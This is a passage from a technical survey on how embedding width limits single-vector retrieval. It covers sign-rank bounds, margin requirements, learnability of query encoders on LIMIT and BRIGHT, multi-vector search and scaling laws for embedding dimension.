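Alon, Frankl and Rödl had shown in 1985 that even 12 dimensions are more than necessary. The relevance judgments can be written as a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, with +1 for relevant and −1 for irrelevant. The *sign rank* of this table is the smallest rank of any table of numbers with the same pattern of signs. The number of dimensions that search needs is either the sign rank or one less. They proved that if each query has at most r relevant documents, the sign rank is at most 2r + 1, however large N is.

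The polynomial code from the section on decoders shows why. If documents 3 and 7 are relevant, the query vector holds the five coefficients of

1/2 − (t − 3)²(t − 7)²

The vector for document t holds the powers 1, t, t², t³ and t⁴. Its dot product with the query vector is 1/2 for documents 3 and 7 and negative for all the others, so five dimensions are enough for r = 2. Scaling the vectors to length 1 does not change any signs.

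*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to argue that width cannot explain the failures on LIMIT. *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives matching limits for several measures of similarity, including Euclidean distance.

But the five-dimensional solution is useless in practice because its margin is tiny. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, calculate that the construction guarantees a margin of (2N)^(−2r) · (2r)^(−1/4). For 50,000 documents and r = 2, this is about 7 × 10⁻²¹, far below the rounding error of even 64-bit numbers. A better five-dimensional arrangement may exist, but the packing bound limits the margin of any that covers every pair to at most 0.015.

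### The width needed for a good margin

A large margin lets a system store its vectors at low precision and tolerate small changes to a document. It also helps with queries that have more relevant documents than usual. Bangachev and colleagues prove that if every set of r documents is retrievable with margin γ, then so is every set of up to r + 2γr.

The largest possible margin shrinks as r grows. If all the document vectors are perpendicular, a query vector pointing equally towards r of them scores 1/√r for each and 0 for the rest, so the gap is 1/√r and the margin is half that, 1/(2√r). Wang and colleagues prove that no arrangement does noticeably better when N is much larger than r. For r = 100, the largest possible gap is therefore about 0.1. The packing bound's example required a gap of 0.2, which is impossible at any width once r is above about 25, so its figure of 3,296 for r = 1,000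 is based on a gap that no system could achieve.

Giving N documents mutually perpendicular vectors takes N dimensions, but Bangachev and colleagues show that a width of order r log(N/r) is necessary and sufficient for a margin of order 1/√r. This is the same rate as in compressed sensing. For r = 10, increasing the number of documents from a million to a trillion multiplies the required width by only about 2.2.

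To prove that this width is enough, they start with the best document vectors in a large space and project them at random into a smaller one. An older proof preserved the score of every query with every document. With about N^r queries, that takes a width of order r² log N. The new proof preserves much less:

1. Flip the sign of every irrelevant document's vector. A query vector with margin γ around a cut-off of 0 exists exactly when every weighted average of the resulting vectors has length at least γ.
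2. A plain average of about 1/γ² of the vectors, with repeats allowed, comes close to any such weighted average. There are at most (2N)^T plain averages of T vectors.
3. The projection only has to preserve the lengths of these plain averages. The logarithm of their number is of order r log N, since 1/γ² is of order r, and the required width grows at the same rate.
4. By the first step, a suitable query vector must then exist in the smaller space, although the proof doesn't construct it.

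The theorem gives a growth rate rather than a usable width, because the constant in the proof is very large.

Bangachev and colleagues also repeated the experiment with directly optimised vectors, using a sigmoid loss, which judges each pair of query and document separately. Weller and colleagues had used the InfoNCE loss, in which all the documents compete for each query. With the sigmoid loss, the required width stayed close to five and barely depended on N. The cubic curve therefore reflects the training method, not a geometric limit. However, text search models rarely use the sigmoid loss, and Weller and colleagues say it performs worse for text.

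### A simple code that real models don't find

The constructions so far fit vectors to a known list of queries, while a search engine has to handle new ones. A simple code could handle new queries on LIMIT. The dataset has 1,850 different attributes, so a model with 4,096 dimensions could give each attribute its own axis and answer any "Who likes X?" query perfectly. A model with 1,024 dimensions could give each attribute a random direction and represent a profile by the sum of its 48 attributes. A relevant profile would then be in the top 100 about 96% of the time, according to the interference formula from the section on decoders. The best trained model reached 18.9% with 4,096 dimensions.

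Weller and colleagues found that training on similar examples helped little. A model fine-tuned on queries about other attributes reached a recall at 10 of only 2.8%. When they trained it on the test queries themselves, recall at 10 was 98%, even with 32 dimensions. The model could therefore produce suitable vectors, but it hadn't learned a rule that carried over to new attributes.

S and colleagues had more success with a random split of LIMIT-style data. Fine-tuning raised recall at 10 from about 1% to 40% for a single-vector model, and from 40% to 98% for a model with one vector per token. The two teams built their training sets differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Fine-tuning also reduced recall at 100 on MS MARCO, a standard set of web queries, by more than 40% for the single-vector model and about 1% for the other model.

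### What the document vectors allow and what query encoders learn

LIMIT is artificial, so ordinary search tasks may not show the same pattern. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 datasets. They kept an existing model's document vectors fixed and, for each query, used the known answers to search for the query vector that best ranked the relevant documents above the rest. The resulting recall is a lower bound on what the document vectors allow, because the search may have missed a better query vector.

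They counted only the top r results for a query with r relevant documents. DistilBERT, a small model with a width of 768, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, with a width of 2,560, each had recall above 95% on 17 of the 20 datasets. When they trained the query encoders and tested them on new queries, each model's recall exceeded 50% on only three datasets. On the 12 datasets of BRIGHT, whose queries require reasoning, the trained Qwen3 encoder averaged 98% recall on its training queries and 25% on new ones.

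The contrast was sharpest on LIMIT. After training on 700 of the queries, Qwen3 had a recall of 1.000 on those and 0.068 on the other 300. GTE-ModernColBERT, which keeps one vector per token, scored 1.000 and 0.998. The other 300 queries had the same 46 profiles as answers, so both models had already been trained on every relevant document.

Random document vectors would often match the 95% figure, so it is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose 100,000 documents have random directions at d = 768, and five of them are relevant. A query vector pointing equally towards those five scores about 0.45 for each, while the highest score among the others is about 0.16. High recall in this test therefore shows that the embedding dimension is large enough, but it doesn't show that the vectors are arranged in a way a query encoder could learn. Most of the BRIGHT datasets also had fewer than 100 training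 queries, and Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that other training methods might do better.

They also prove that a good encoder can exist but be hard to learn. In their artificial task, each document has a short binary code, and each bit of the right code for a query depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of words from a hidden list. A small network can compute this, but any method that learns only from averages over the training data needs exponentially many averages. A method that examines individual examples can solve the task quickly with ordinary algebra.

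Geometry did seem to matter on one dataset, TREC-COVID, whose queries have an average of 494 relevant documents out of 171,332. The best recall Wikum and colleagues found was 49% at a width of 768 and 74% at 2,560. With r = 494 and N = 171,332, r ln(N/r) is about 2,900, which is more than either width, while for LIMIT it is about 20. The formula omits a constant and covers every possible set of documents, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that searches with hundreds of right answers need much wider vectors than searches with a few.

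### Several vectors per document

In *multi-vector search*, documents and queries have a separate vector for each token. The system finds each query vector's highest dot product with any of the document's vectors, then averages these maximums to score the document. A query about quokkas can match the word "Quokkas" in a profile without interference from the other 47 items.

S and colleagues calculated the size of this effect in a simple model where each query is for one item and each document lists n items. The chance that a random irrelevant document scores higher than a relevant one falls exponentially with d/n for single vectors, but with d/log n for multiple vectors. This matters more in larger collections, because each added document is another chance for an error. When they added passages from MS MARCO to a collection of scientific abstracts, a single-vector model's recall at 10 fell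 by roughly 20%.

Multiple vectors can also express some kinds of relevance much more compactly than a single vector can. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, consider queries with several conditions, each of which a document can satisfy in several ways, such as "black or brown, and cotton or linen". Taking the maximum works like "or", because one match is enough. Averaging works like "and", because only a document that meets every condition gets the top score. They prove that single vectors need a width that grows exponentially with the number of conditions just to rank the documents correctly, while the total size of the multi-vector version grows only with the sixth power of that number.

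This is consistent with the 2r + 1 result because the queries in the proof have an extremely large number of relevant documents. The proof also doesn't describe systems of a realistic size, since even with two conditions the construction gives each document about 770 million vectors. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) and *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (2026) gave earlier proofs, but for the harder task of reproducing the multi-vector scores themselves.

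Agarwal and colleagues also built a shopping test, ANDOR, with 50,000 products and queries of this form. They used Jina Embeddings v4, which can represent a text as one vector or as several, and fine-tuned it for both together. Recall with multiple vectors was still about twice as high at 2 results and 62% higher at 100. The comparison controls for the model and the training data, but not for the size of the representation. A 100-token description gets 12,800 numbers in the multi-vector version and 2,048 in the single-vector version. Each test query also has only two relevant products, so five dimensions could represent the right answers here too. The result is therefore better evidence that multi-vector models learn such rules more easily than that single vectors have too few dimensions to represent them.

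In experiments by Wikum and colleagues, the multi-vector model beat DistilBERT on 9 of the 12 BRIGHT datasets but beat the much larger Qwen3 model on only 3.

### What longer embeddings gain in practice

Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, measured the effect of width directly. They trained 13 models with between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, each at several embedding widths, from 32 for the smallest to 28,672 for the largest. Their main measure was the cross-entropy loss for picking out a relevant passage from among 256 random ones. The results fit

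loss = A/d^α + δ

where A, α and δ are constants fitted to each model and dataset. For a BERT model with 41 million parameters, the formula gives a loss of 1.28 at d = 32, 0.38 at 256 and 0.347 at 1,024. It can never fall below 0.341, so almost all the benefit comes from the first few hundred dimensions.

This levelling off is partly due to the model's design. A final linear layer sets the embedding's width, but this BERT model feeds it only 512 numbers per token. As the section on separating concepts showed, a linear map can't add independent dimensions beyond those 512. The results for very wide embeddings are therefore weak evidence of what a model with that many independent dimensions could do.

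Using a larger model often helped more than using longer embeddings. On one set of web queries, a four-layer BERT model with 8,192-dimensional embeddings did worse than an eight-layer one with 256-dimensional embeddings. The shorter embeddings also need only 1/32 as much storage.

Wider embeddings usually helped on two tasks unlike the training data, finding legal statutes and finding research papers from a description, but the gains were erratic. Several BERT models got worse at finding papers as their embeddings grew. These models had been trained to imitate a teacher model's scores, and Killingback and colleagues suspect that the wider versions did so too closely. The other family of models, Ettin, had no teacher and showed no such decline, but it was also trained on different data.
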